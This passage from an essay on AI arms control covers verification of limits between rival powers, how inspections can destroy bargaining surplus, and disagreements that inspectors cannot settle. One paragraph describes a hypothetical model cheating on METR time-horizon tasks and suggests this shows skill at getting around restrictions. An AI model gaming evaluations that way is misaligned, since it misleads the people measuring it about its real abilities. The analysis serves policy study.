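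Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will find a weapon easier to limit if it is large, slow to build and unlike anything civilians use. They contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects and are hard to tell apart from civilian software. AI systems share features with both. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but someone who counts its chips from outside cannot tell whether they are being used to design drugs or plan an attack. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma for states that may want to limit the military uses of such technologies but do not want to give up valuable civilian ones.

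Closer inspection could expose commercial secrets, military plans and the AI models themselves, since the same data center might hold all three. An inspector who copied a model would gain the capability he had come to measure, which is worse for the inspected side than his learning the location of a weak point.

Forethought hopes that advanced AI will make it possible to verify compliance without revealing compromising information, but warns that a power might be able to secretly amass the technology for a decisive lead. It suggests that each power could at first leave its rival a way to disable its systems, a version of which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A power would then need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the deal, so monitoring could be less precise. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires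 less intrusive monitoring than a limit of zero.

Two parties with full access to a model may still not get a single number they both accept. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. For a hypothetical future model, its estimate might be 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

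The higher estimate would be more than 20 times the lower, and neither scoring rule is obviously wrong for a military comparison. Cheating on a test doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it may show that the model is good at getting around restrictions. If the model belonged to Red, Red could cite the higher figure and Blue the lower, even though both had seen the same results. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing on the scoring rule beforehand, but they would need to anticipate that the model might cheat.

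### How an inspection can destroy the gains from a deal

Inspections have another drawback, even if they are accurate and expose nothing a rival could attack. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that releasing information before people make a deal can prevent them from insuring each other.

In Forethought's example with 10,000 units and logarithmic values, suppose Red and Blue each give themselves a 95% chance of winning because each knows only its own secrets. Each needs about 6,310 units to accept a fixed split, so no such split satisfies both. If an inspection leads them to agree that Red has a 90% chance and Blue 10%, Red needs 3,981 units and Blue needs 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 6,016. If they instead agree on 99% and 1%, the surplus is only 879. The inspection makes a deal possible in both cases, but in the second Red will insist on at least 91% of the units.

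Both sides might still welcome the inspection beforehand, because each expects it to show that the other is overconfident. A party that gives itself a 95% chance of prevailing must think there is at most about a 6% chance that new information will lower its estimate to 10%.

The same inspection harms parties that could already agree. Suppose that Red and Blue have no secrets yet, each is equally likely to be the stronger party, and both put the odds at 50%. If they sign now, each can have 5,000 units. The table shows what happens if they first learn who is stronger and then split the surplus equally.

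| What the inspection shows | Stronger party's share | Weaker party's share | Value to each before the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% against 10% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% against 1% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| Certainty | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each party would value as much as waiting for the result. An inspection that revealed exactly who would win would give each party the same prospects as the contest itself.

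Parties with logarithmic values should therefore sign an agreement without first looking at each other's secrets, if they can. They then need inspections only to check that both are complying. One side may still learn from these inspections that it could win, so they should reveal as little as possible beyond whether both are complying.

If both parties are too confident to accept a fixed split, they could agree before an inspection to limit how much its result affects their shares. For example, if each is 95% confident of winning, they might agree that the party inspectors find stronger will get 7,000 units and the other 3,000. If both trusted the inspectors to identify the party that would have won, each would value this deal at about 6,710 units, compared with 6,310 for the contest. They would still need a reliable measure of strength and a way to make the loser accept the result.

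Parties with linear values gain nothing from insurance. If two such parties disagree only because of secrets, they should want to know everything before they bargain, as long as the inspection itself gives neither side an advantage.

### What inspectors cannot settle

If the parties have different priors, they may still disagree after letting inspectors into every factory and data center. Red might believe that the side with more chips will win, while Blue believes that the side with better researchers will. If inspectors confirmed that Red has more chips and Blue has better researchers, each side would become more confident of winning. A realistic test might change their minds, but it would have to resemble the contest closely, and both sides might be unwilling to reveal their methods.

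Inspections also cannot show which values moral reflection would favor. If the Americans expect an impartial AI to endorse liberalism and the Chinese expect it to endorse socialism, a complete list of each country's weapons gives neither a reason to change its prediction. The list could correct each side's estimate of its chance of prevailing by force, but it would not affect how likely each side thinks its rivals are to be persuaded.
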